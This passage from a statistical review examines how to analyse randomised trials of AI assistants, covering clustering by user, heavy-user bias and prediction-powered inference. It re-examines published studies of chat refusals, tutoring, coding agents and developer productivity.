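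1 + ((1 + CV²)m − 1)ρ = 1 + (5 × 10 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8.

The term (1 + CV²)m is the average from Bakshy and Eckles's formula, the expected number of sessions held by the user of a randomly chosen session. It has risen from 10 to 50, so the standard error is 0.69 × √10.8, or about 2.3 points, and the 95% interval around the 2-point gain runs from −2.5 to 6.5. To reduce the standard error to 1.16 points again, the company would need about 7,700 users with the same uneven habits. An analyst who ignored clustering would report a standard error of 0.69 and would find a statistically significant difference between two identical models 55% of the time.

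This calculation assumes that heavy and light users are equally successful on average and that ρ is the same for both. If both hold, unequal use makes the trial less precise, but the cluster-robust formula still estimates that precision well, because 200 heavy users are enough to average over.

### When one cluster dominates

The formula stops working well when one person has all the extra sessions. If we return to ten sessions per user but give one user of model B 1,000, the true standard error is again about 2.3 points, and more than three quarters of the variance comes from that user.

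A cluster-robust standard error adds up one squared total per user, so it is reliable only if many users contribute to the sum. Here the heavy user's square can outweigh all the others combined. If that user solves 60% of their problems, like everyone else, the reported standard error is about 1.1 points. If they solve 90%, it is about 2.7 points. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the standard error varies much less than this.

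The formula also underestimates how far a very large cluster deviates. It measures each cluster's distance from the average of its condition, but a large cluster pulls that average towards itself. If a cluster holds a share *w* of the sessions on B, its residuals reflect only a fraction 1 − *w* of its true deviation. This hardly matters for the user with 1,000 sessions, whose share is 9%. But if the company assigns whole workspaces and one workspace holds half of the sessions on B, the formula counts only half of that workspace's deviation. If nothing else varied, B's average would then be about two reported standard errors from its true value, however well or badly the workspace did.

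In the extreme case, only one workspace gets B. B's average is then that workspace's average, so the workspace's residuals sum to exactly zero and the formula assigns no error to B's result, however many workspaces use model A. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the standard error can then be too small by a factor of five or more.

In another simulation, one cluster held half the sample. The false positive rate rose as the researchers added clusters, and approached 50% with 201 clusters. Studies of US corporate law come close to this situation, because about half of all American companies are incorporated in Delaware.

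MacKinnon and colleagues say no particular number of clusters is always enough, although some textbooks suggest 42 or 50. The usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 very different ones. Tiny clusters do little harm but add little information, so a trial with five large organisations and 15 tiny ones effectively has five clusters.

### Simulations with heavy-tailed cluster sizes

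Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, simulated 50 clusters, ten of them treated, and drew the cluster sizes from a *power law*. When a given size doubles, clusters above it become 16 times rarer with an exponent of 4 but only twice as rare with an exponent of 1, so the lower exponent is likely to produce a few very large clusters. They ran 10,000 simulated trials for each exponent and counted how often a test at the 5% level rejected the true value of the effect.

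| Exponent | Usual clustered method | With the jackknife | Clusters weighted equally | Equal weights and jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 27.2% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 6.8% |

The *jackknife* leaves out one cluster at a time, recomputes the estimate and bases the standard error on how much the results differ. The usual method gave too many false positives even in the mildest case, partly because only ten clusters got the treatment and their outcomes were much noisier than those of the other clusters. Equal weights do very well in this table, but the simulation gave every cluster the same treatment effect, so changing the weights couldn't change the right answer, although it can in a real trial.

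In *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023) prove that the usual method works in large samples only if the largest cluster's contribution becomes negligible. If cluster sizes follow a power law with an exponent below 2, that contribution never becomes negligible, however many clusters are added. They also examined 31 articles from two leading economics journals, and their tests rejected the assumption behind the usual method in 24 of them.

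A common sufficient condition is that the largest cluster's size squared, divided by the total number of observations, approaches zero as the sample grows. With 200 heavy users, this ratio is 70²/20,000, or about 0.25. With one user who has 1,000 sessions, it is about 48. The ratio has no exact cutoff, but it is easy to compute before a trial.

Clusters of equal size can cause the same problem if the outcome, such as the amount of generated code a user accepts, has extreme values. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) makes this argument informally for trade between countries, where one very large flow can dominate a country's total.

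Companies can test their own old logs much as Bakshy and Eckles did, by randomly assigning fake conditions to the real users or workspaces many times and counting how often the clustered interval excludes zero. If they plan to give B to three of 20 workspaces, each fake trial should also assign B to three of the 20.

### Corrections that keep the estimate

The simplest corrections widen the confidence interval without changing what the trial estimates. Standard software multiplies the variance by about G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with a larger threshold from the *t* distribution. With 20 workspaces, the standard error grows by 2.6% and the threshold rises to 2.09. With 2,000 users, neither change matters. These corrections account for a small number of clusters, but not for one cluster being much larger than the rest.

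The jackknife deals with the largest cluster more directly. Leaving that cluster out also removes its pull on the average, so the calculation shows more of its deviation. When clusters are large, software can compute the estimate and its jackknife standard error in about the time it usually takes to compute the estimate alone, according to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023).

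MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely adding a *wild cluster bootstrap*. For the comparison of models A and B, it works as follows:

1. Assume that the models are equally good, and compute every session's residual from the overall success rate, here 61%.
2. Flip a coin for each cluster. On heads, keep all its residuals, and on tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Recompute the difference between the models and divide it by its clustered standard error.
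4. Repeat this 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of these ratios that are further from zero than the real one.

If the standard error is too small in the real data, it is probably too small in the altered copies as well, so the real ratio is compared with other inflated ratios instead of the standard threshold. Five clusters allow only 31 sign patterns besides the original, so analysts with fewer than about 12 clusters should draw from six possible multipliers instead of two.

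Researchers disagree about how far to trust this method. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that, with few clusters, the known proof of its validity seems to require the clusters to be quite similar. Chiang and colleagues prove that it fails when the largest clusters remain a non-negligible share of the sample as the sample grows. They propose using smaller subsamples of clusters instead. This also keeps the original estimate, but it still fails for the most extreme distributions of cluster size.

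A company that randomised its own users or workspaces can also use the permutation test described earlier. Under the test's sharp null hypothesis, the p-value is valid for clusters of any size. But the test can't make up for too little information in the trial. If one of 20 workspaces gets B, there are only 20 possible assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05.

### Capping and equal weights

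Other remedies reduce the influence of heavy users, which also changes the estimand. The next table uses the example with 200 heavy users and ρ = 0.2.

| How sessions count | Standard error | What the trial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Every session equally | 2.3 points | The effect averaged over all sessions |
| At most the first 20 per user | 1.6 points | The effect averaged over those early sessions |
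| Every user equally | 1.4 points | The effect on the average user |

The cap discards half of the sessions and still lowers the standard error by more than a quarter. But it also removes every session after a user's 20th, so if people learn to use B well only after a month, the capped result will miss this. Keeping a random 20 sessions per user avoids favouring early ones, though heavy users still count for less than their real share of the work.

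Sasaki and Wang's remedy is to weight users equally. As the case of Ana and Ben showed, the average over users can have the opposite sign from the average over sessions, so a company that needs the average over sessions can't switch to the average over users just because it is more precise.

### A re-analysis of refusals in chat logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, shows how much these choices can matter in real conversations with assistants. This observational study uses public chat logs to estimate whether people leave a conversation after the model refuses their first request. It relies on the randomness in how models generate text, because the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev adjusts for the prompt's content and risk score, but other differences between the conversations could still bias the results.

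The largest dataset for a single model has 36,410 conversations with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Of these, 92.9% came from internet addresses with more than one conversation. Kireyev treats each address as a user, which is approximate because people can share or change addresses. The table gives the estimated effect of a refusal on the chance that the user sends another message, in percentage points, with three 95% intervals.

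| Model | Estimate | Conversations independent | Clustered by user | Clustered by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −14.6 to −12.2 | −19.7 to −7.1 | −18.3 to −8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 | +6.0 to +10.3 | −5.9 to +22.2 | +0.3 to +16.0 |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.1 to −1.7 | −4.4 to −1.5 | −4.9 to −0.9 |

Clustering by user made the interval for GPT-4 Turbo about five times as wide, though it still excluded zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard error grew by a factor of 6.55, a design effect of about 43, and a result that had seemed clear no longer did. The average address in that dataset had only three conversations, so a few very heavy users must account for much of the uncertainty. For GPT-4o, most conversations came from people who appeared only once, and clustering made little difference.

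A *prompt cluster* groups conversations that open with nearly the same text. Clustering by prompt is useful when many people paste the same template, but it doesn't replace clustering by user. Across the nine datasets with both kinds of interval, the user-clustered interval was wider in five and the prompt-clustered interval in four. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a way to allow for both, in which the analyst adds the variances from the two kinds of clustering and subtracts the variance from clustering by each combination of user and prompt, which would otherwise be counted twice.

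Four other datasets in Kireyev's main analysis had no user identifiers, so Kireyev could cluster only by prompt. This barely changed their intervals, but how much clustering by user would have widened them is unknown. Across all 13 datasets, ten estimates were statistically significant when Kireyev treated conversations as independent, and seven were significant after clustering.

Kireyev also compared pairs of conversations that began with similar prompts, one refused and one answered. In the three largest datasets of risky prompts, both conversations came from the same address in 77–84% of pairs. Kireyev then matched each refused conversation to an answered one from a different address. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. For the GPT-4 Turbo version above, it moved further from zero, from −11.9 to −27.6 points. The prompts in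 the new pairs were less similar, which may explain part of these changes.

Kireyev attributes the positive result for GPT-3.5 Turbo to persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of the follow-up messages in that dataset were empty, which made the model respond again, often with the content it had refused. Of the other follow-ups, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Pairs from the same person can also be contaminated, because someone who gets a refusal may abandon that chat and paste the same prompt into a new one.

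### Heavy users arrive first

Short trials also over-represent frequent users, a bias that no standard error measures. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day trial includes all the daily users but only about 50 of the others, so daily users make up two thirds of the sample instead of half.

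Suppose model B raises the success rate of daily users by 10 points and doesn't help the others. The true average over users is 5 points, but a one-day trial would give about 6.7. Running the trial for a week would almost remove this error. But if the less frequent users came only about once a month, just 38% of them would have appeared after two weeks, and the trial would still give about 7.3 points.

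A person who uses the product on a share *p* of days appears at least once in *k* days with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Wang and colleagues show that when a product has many very infrequent users, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, so doubling the length of the trial only roughly halves it. Recruiting more users for the same two weeks doesn't reduce the bias, but it narrows the confidence interval, which makes the biased estimate look more certain.

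This is a drawback of weighting users equally. An average over sessions largely avoids the problem if usage is stable, because people who haven't appeared yet have no sessions to leave out.

Wang and colleagues propose a correction. If the estimate after *k* days is h(k) = a + b/k, where *a* is the true effect, then

k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1) = a.

The correction uses all the data by computing h(k − 1) with each day left out in turn and averaging the results. In simulated 14-day trials with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.002. The uncorrected bias was about as large as one standard error, which would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to roughly 84%. When the simulation also included a novelty effect that faded with use, the correction reduced the bias from 0.037 to 0.013.

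The correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people come back. A version that solves problems in fewer visits, or that people enjoy more, would violate this assumption. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest first checking whether active days per user are the same in both groups.

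## Trials that randomised sessions or tasks

A University of Montreal team entered Milabot, a voice chatbot for small talk, in Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize competition. Milabot had 22 components that could each propose a reply, and the team wanted to compare several *policies* for choosing among the proposed replies. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system picked a policy at random for each new conversation and then recorded the user's score from 1 to 5.

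The Milabot team discarded scores from anyone who had scored Milabot before, because someone who enjoyed the first conversation might be more generous in the next. Each person therefore contributed only one score, so there was no clustering by user to correct for. The filter also didn't bias the comparison, because it depended only on what happened before the current conversation was randomly assigned. It didn't exclude people who had talked to Milabot without scoring it, and it couldn't remove expectations users had formed from other teams' chatbots.

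The team discarded these scores, and with them most of its evidence about repeated use. The trial measures first impressions, so a policy would not score lower if users tired of its jokes by the third conversation. Serban and colleagues suggest that returning users would probably prefer the policy that stayed closest to the topic, which the discarded scores could have tested.

The ranking of the two best policies kept changing across three consecutive trials. One policy, here called Q, had learned from simulated conversations, and the other, R, from real users' scores.

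| Dates in 2017 | Policy Q | Policy R | Q minus R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.86 ± 0.21 | +0.29 |
| 6 to 15 August | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | −0.14 |
| 15 to 21 August | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 3.03 ± 0.18 | +0.03 |

The first trial compared six policies, and luck usually raises the best of six scores a little. American schools also reopened during these weeks, so fewer children may have been talking to Milabot, and the team made small improvements between the first two trials. Averaging the three differences, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives Q an advantage of about −0.01 points, plus or minus 0.13. The team's headline score of 3.15 comes from the first trial alone.

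### Human tutors and a supervised model in five schools

A more recent trial kept its returning users and relied on them for precision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools.

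The LearnLM trial used two levels of random assignment. The platform first assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question of a study unit wrong, and the other 74 to chat with a tutor instead. At the start of every session, it then randomly assigned each student in the chat group either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human tutor who approved, edited or replaced each message before sending it. The same 17 tutors worked in both kinds of session. Students saw an identical interface in both, but the tutors knew which kind they were in.

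After receiving help, students tried the same question again. If they were still wrong, they got two attempts at a new question on the same topic before moving to the next unit. The team measured success at three points in this sequence.

| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | LearnLM minus human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 points (−1.7 to 5.4) |
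| Gets any question in the unit right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 points (−2.5 to 3.3) |
| Gets the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 points (−1.4 to 12.4) |

The ranges are 95% *credible intervals*, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints at helping students correct a mistake. The comparison between LearnLM and human tutors is much less certain. The team highlights the 5.5-point gain on the next unit, which it calls knowledge transfer, and estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM is better on this measure. But the interval includes zero, and this was the most favourable of three outcomes.

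Another weakness of the transfer result is that it includes only students who started the next unit on the same day. They did so after 376 of 504 sessions with a human tutor (75%) and 328 of 467 with LearnLM (70%). Chance could explain this gap, but excluding students after random assignment can bias the comparison. Tutors reported that LearnLM kept questioning students who already had the answer. If its sessions took longer, slower students may have run out of lesson time and been excluded, which would make LearnLM look better.

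The LearnLM condition also included a qualified teacher, acting as a tutor, who could overrule the model. Tutors sent 74.4% of the model's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors. But 44% of the tutors' edits adjusted the pace, usually to let a student move on. The trial therefore doesn't show how well LearnLM would teach without supervision.

#### How the analysis handled repeated sessions

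The 74 tutored students contributed 971 sessions, about 13 each. The team modelled the probability of a right answer with a Bayesian logistic regression, adjusting for each student's earlier performance. They estimated that performance from ten weeks of answers before the trial, using a model with a separate term for each student. The appendix describes no such term in the regressions for the trial itself, so these regressions appear to treat a student's sessions as independent after adjusting for earlier performance.

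This matters little for comparing LearnLM with human tutors, since the platform assigned those by session, but it matters more for comparing tutoring with hints, which were assigned by student. On transfer, LearnLM's advantage over hints was 10.1 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4. If the intraclass correlation was still 0.1 after the adjustment, and students had similar numbers of sessions, the interval should be about 30% wider but would still exclude zero.

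Cancelled sessions cause a different problem. If a student cancelled before the first message arrived, the platform showed a hint, and the analysis counted the session as a hint. This moved impatient students from the tutoring group into the results for hints, so the comparison between tutoring and hints isn't an intention-to-treat analysis. The team argues that the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors is safe, because students couldn't yet know which one they had. This holds only if both kinds of session started equally fast. The counts of 504 and 467 show no sign of a problem, assuming each kind was equally likely to be assigned.

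#### What students and tutors carried over

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives two caveats about its design. First, students alternated between LearnLM and human tutors, so the trial can't show the cumulative effect of months with either one, and therefore can't estimate the global effect. Second, three of the five tutors interviewed said that supervising LearnLM had taught them something, such as asking students how they had reached an answer. If they used this when tutoring alone, they improved the human condition and shrank the measured difference.

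The team recommends that future trials keep each student on one type of support throughout and test them over several months with external exams. This would solve the first problem but not the second. Tutors who worked with both groups could still pass on what they had learned from LearnLM, so each condition would also need its own tutors.

### Star ratings for a coding agent

The trial in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* was much larger, with over 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. It tested versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and runs code on a user's instructions. The researchers randomly assigned a version to each new conversation. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, the interface prompted the user for a rating of one to five stars, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each session.

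Two of the four comparisons changed the underlying model. The third showed users the agent's plan as a task list, which the agent updated as it worked. The fourth compared having the agent summarise the older part of a long conversation after 80 steps or after 120. Summarising sooner saves money but may lose details.

| Change | Effect on satisfaction, ratings alone | Effect with predicted ratings added |
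|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

These figures come from the paper's full results. Its main text gives slightly larger effects for the two model changes, 5.9% and −7.8%. All three models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are more useful as evidence about the method than for choosing a model.

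The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the planning or memory features, and that summarising sooner saves money without making users less satisfied. The second conclusion is too strong. The trial found no significant difference between the memory settings, but the interval runs from −1.6% to 13.2%, so it can't rule out a large one. It also isn't clear which setting a positive number favours.

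In rated sessions, users also sent about 30% fewer messages to GPT-5 than to Claude Sonnet 4, and 45% of GPT-5 sessions included a push of code to a shared repository, compared with 61% of Claude Sonnet 4 sessions. The researchers infer that users gave up earlier with GPT-5. But users who could see a plan also sent about 30% fewer messages, 13 per session instead of 19, and they gave slightly higher ratings. The paper's discussion wrongly describes this drop in messages as an increase and as a sign of engagement. A short session can mean that the user gave up or that the agent got it right the first time.

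### Filling in the missing ratings

Users rated only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in total. To use the unrated sessions as well, the researchers trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, including the user's tone, the number of messages, and whether the agent had pushed code. They then combined the real and predicted ratings using *prediction-powered inference*, a method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

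If a researcher simply treated predictions as real ratings, any systematic error in the predictor would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference uses the rated sessions to correct for this. For each condition, the estimated average rating is

μ = Ȳ + λ(f̄<sub>unrated</sub> − f̄<sub>rated</sub>).

Here Ȳ is the average real rating, f̄<sub>unrated</sub> and f̄<sub>rated</sub> are the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions, and λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the real ratings average 4.1, and the predictions average 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones. The rated sessions seem to be slightly better than the unrated ones by chance. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls by half of the 0.2-point gap, to 4.0. If the predictions are always half a star too low, the error cancels because it affects both averages equally. The researchers compute this estimate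 for each condition and subtract one from the other.

The software sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ = 0, the method uses only the real ratings, so a useless predictor should do little harm.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out three assumptions behind the basic method:

- the rated and unrated sessions come from the same population;
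- the predictor learned from data that the analysis doesn't use;
- the predictor's inputs are available for every session.

The OpenHands researchers report that the method narrowed their confidence intervals by almost 40% on average, which made two more of the four results statistically significant. There are reasons to doubt this figure.

#### Why a 40% gain is too large

Suppose there are *n* rated and *N* unrated sessions, and *r* is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. If the second assumption holds, the best choice of λ multiplies the interval's width by

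√(1 − r² × N/(N + n)).

The researchers' preferred predictor, a *random forest* that averages many decision trees, had a correlation of 0.29 on sessions outside its training data. With about 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, the interval should shrink to √(1 − 0.29² × 0.95), or 0.96 of its original width, a gain of 4%. The reported gains were 61.5% for the first model change, 26% for the second, 65% for the visible plan and 5.5% for the memory setting. A gain of more than 60% requires a correlation above 0.9.

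The researchers attribute the differences between comparisons to how well the predictor explains each set of sessions. But a predictor with an overall correlation of 0.29 seems unlikely to exceed 0.9 in two of the four comparisons. More likely, the random forest was trained on the same ratings that the researchers then used to correct it. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its errors on those sessions would be very small and the formula would overstate its accuracy. The paper describes using held-out predictions to measure the predictor's accuracy, but not to calculate the effects.

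The simpler predictors support this explanation. Logistic regression, which has little capacity to memorise, had a correlation of 0.24 and narrowed the intervals by 3–6%, close to what the formula predicts. Another flexible method, gradient boosting, had a correlation of only 0.27 but narrowed one interval by 51%.

Song and colleagues call this mistake *double-dipping* and show that it can make intervals much too narrow. They took 46,418 homes with known prices, hid most of the prices, and repeatedly estimated how price relates to income and other factors. When they trained the predictor on 1,000 separate homes plus the 1,000 in the analysis, the intervals were about a third of their usual width, and the 90% intervals for income contained the true value only 51% of the time. When they trained it only on the separate homes, coverage was 89% with the tuned version of the method, and the intervals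 were about 8% narrower than without predictions.

A researcher can easily avoid this problem by dividing the rated sessions into five parts and predicting the ratings in each part with a model trained on the other four. Until someone repeats the OpenHands analysis this way, the column based on ratings alone is safer to use. In that column, only the drop from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 is statistically significant.

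#### Are the sessions independent?

The interval formula also treats sessions as independent, although the same user could contribute several sessions under different versions. The researchers point out that only 12.75% of the people who left ratings did so in more than one session, but their other figures imply that this small group supplied about half of the ratings. Nearly 1,000 people left the 1,747 ratings. About 870 of them rated one session each, so the other roughly 870 ratings came from fewer than 130 people, or about seven per person.

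Because the trial assigned conversations, the main danger is that a few users may like or dislike one version for their own reasons. Clustering by user would account for this. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends prediction-powered inference to clustered samples, with bootstrap intervals.

#### Who leaves a rating

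Even a perfect predictor trained on separate data would not make the rated sessions typical. The OpenHands researchers compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features, and the only notable difference was that rated sessions had more messages. A randomly chosen rated session is longer than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time. The researchers conclude that users who leave no rating probably have similar experiences to those who do. But they could compare only what they had measured, and two users with equally long and polite conversations may still differ in satisfaction.

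In a comparison between versions, the bigger risk is that the version affects which users leave a rating. Suppose models A and B each handle 1,000 sessions, and that satisfied users would give five stars and dissatisfied users would give two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 500 |
| Dissatisfied users | 400 | 500 |
| True average rating | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Satisfied users who rate | 30 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
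| Dissatisfied users who rate | 20 (5%) | 10 (2%) |
| Average of the ratings received | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Dissatisfied users of B close the window without leaving a rating, so B appears better although it is worse. More traffic wouldn't help, because ratings from dissatisfied users would still be missing.

Something similar could have affected the comparison with GPT-5, because people sent it fewer messages, and people who send fewer messages are less likely to leave a rating. The percentages in the paper's results correspond to 133 rated sessions with GPT-5 and 231 with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper doesn't report how many sessions each version handled in total, so GPT-5 may have been assigned fewer sessions, or its users may have rated less often. If the GPT-5 users who didn't leave a rating were mostly dissatisfied, the true gap is larger than the reported one, and if they were mostly satisfied,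 it is smaller.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't generally solve this. Song and colleagues made expensive homes up to ten times as likely as others to have a known price, and every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that ignored predictions. Some extensions of the method can correct for uneven rating rates, but only if the rates depend solely on things the researcher has recorded, such as the number of messages, and not on satisfaction that the log doesn't reflect. A company that needs a dependable answer could have reviewers grade a random sample of sessions from each condition, but the grades would measure the reviewers' judgement, which may differ from the user's.

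### Ratings compared with benchmarks

The OpenHands researchers also checked whether standard coding benchmarks predict what users prefer. They matched seven benchmarks to similar kinds of real work, such as writing tests or building a program from scratch. For each pair of models, they compared the difference in benchmark scores with the difference in user ratings.

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of work. The results differed most for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but almost 18% lower with users. GPT-5 was much better by both measures at fixing failures in automated builds.

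For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers report a correlation of 0.66 between benchmark differences and rating differences. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in the table, but recalculating it from the table's seven rows gives about +0.3. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because seven points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Even for the first pair, a 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. Some of the rating differences also come from as few as 35 rated sessions per group. The evidence shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still get lower ratings overall, but it doesn't show that benchmarks and ratings are unrelated or move in opposite directions.

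### When people choose which tasks to enter

Some researchers randomise tasks that people define in advance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this design to measure whether AI tools make programmers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The trial went as follows:

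1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time spent.

Each task was fixed before the draw, so it stayed the same whether or not AI was allowed. This avoids a problem in many studies of programming, where AI can raise counts of lines of code or completed changes by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. The effect was the average time when AI was allowed divided by the average time when it was not allowed, minus one. This is an intention-to-treat effect because developers could choose not to use AI when it was allowed.

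The developers completed 246 tasks, and allowing AI made them take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The raw gap was 34%, but the analysis adjusted for the fact that the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts before the coin flip. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result describes early-2025 tools, used here by people who knew their projects extremely well.

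Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers entered, but it can't make those tasks typical of their work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would then save 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial includes only six tasks, and the measured saving is about 8%. That estimate is correct for those six tasks but far too low for all ten.

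By the next trial, developers' reluctance to work without AI had become a serious problem. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from August 2025 onwards. In surveys, 30–50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others declined to join the study, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

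The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the missing tasks and people are those for which developers expected AI to help most. This is plausible, but developers in the first trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them, so the tasks they expect AI to speed up may not be the ones it does.

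Some developers were less likely to complete a task if it was assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. This is worse than withholding tasks beforehand, because it makes the two groups of tasks differ. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI looks too short. Developers also found it hard to report their time accurately, since they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

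A company comparing two versions of an assistant should have less trouble of this kind, because users don't register their requests in advance and they get an assistant either way. But if users can tell which version they have, they may save an important job for the better one, or open new chats until they get it.

METR considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer withhold individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 METR pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about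 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't choose an easier task, but the result covers only one task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

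## Trials that randomised users

A trial that keeps each user on one version of an assistant can measure outcomes that span several sessions, such as whether people return and how much they use the assistant in a fortnight. Five reports published in 2026 describe trials that mostly used such outcomes. However, a version that changes how often people return also changes which sessions and users remain in the comparison.

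### GitHub Copilot: one editing model instead of three

GitHub Copilot suggests code at the cursor, changes to nearby lines and changes further away, and it used to call a separate model for each. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how Microsoft replaced these models in two phases. One model first took over nearby and distant edits, and a further-trained version then also took over code at the cursor.

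For each trial, Microsoft drew a new random sample of users of the stable version of VS Code, its code editor, and split it equally between conditions. Most trials ran for 7 to 14 days, and the shortest ran for 5. Nearly every metric has one value per user, so the analysis needs no correction for clustering by user.

Microsoft mainly wanted faster responses without worse suggestions. A candidate therefore had to improve its target metric, such as response time, without a statistically significant worsening in any *guardrail metric*. The guardrail metrics included accepted suggestions, dismissed suggestions and how much accepted code users kept.

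| Change relative to the control | Phase 1 | Phase 2, new model only | Phase 2, new model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a suggestion appears | −6.8% ± 2.0 | −10.8% ± 1.6 | −11.0% ± 1.1 |
| Accepted suggestions | −2.6% ± 9.4 | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +16.0% ± 19.1 | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Accepted code kept for 30 seconds | +2.9% ± 9.1 | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |

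No guardrail got significantly worse in phase 1, but the interval for dismissals runs from −3% to +35%, so the trial can't rule out that users dismissed a third more suggestions. The Microsoft team acknowledges that a non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equivalent, and it also considers the width of the intervals and the results of internal testing. Tannenbaum used a stricter rule in the trial of sales assistants. The whole confidence interval had to stay below a limit, such as a rise of 0.5 percentage points in customers' return rate. Under this rule, Copilot's phase 1 model would have failed if the limit had been a 10% increase in dismissals.

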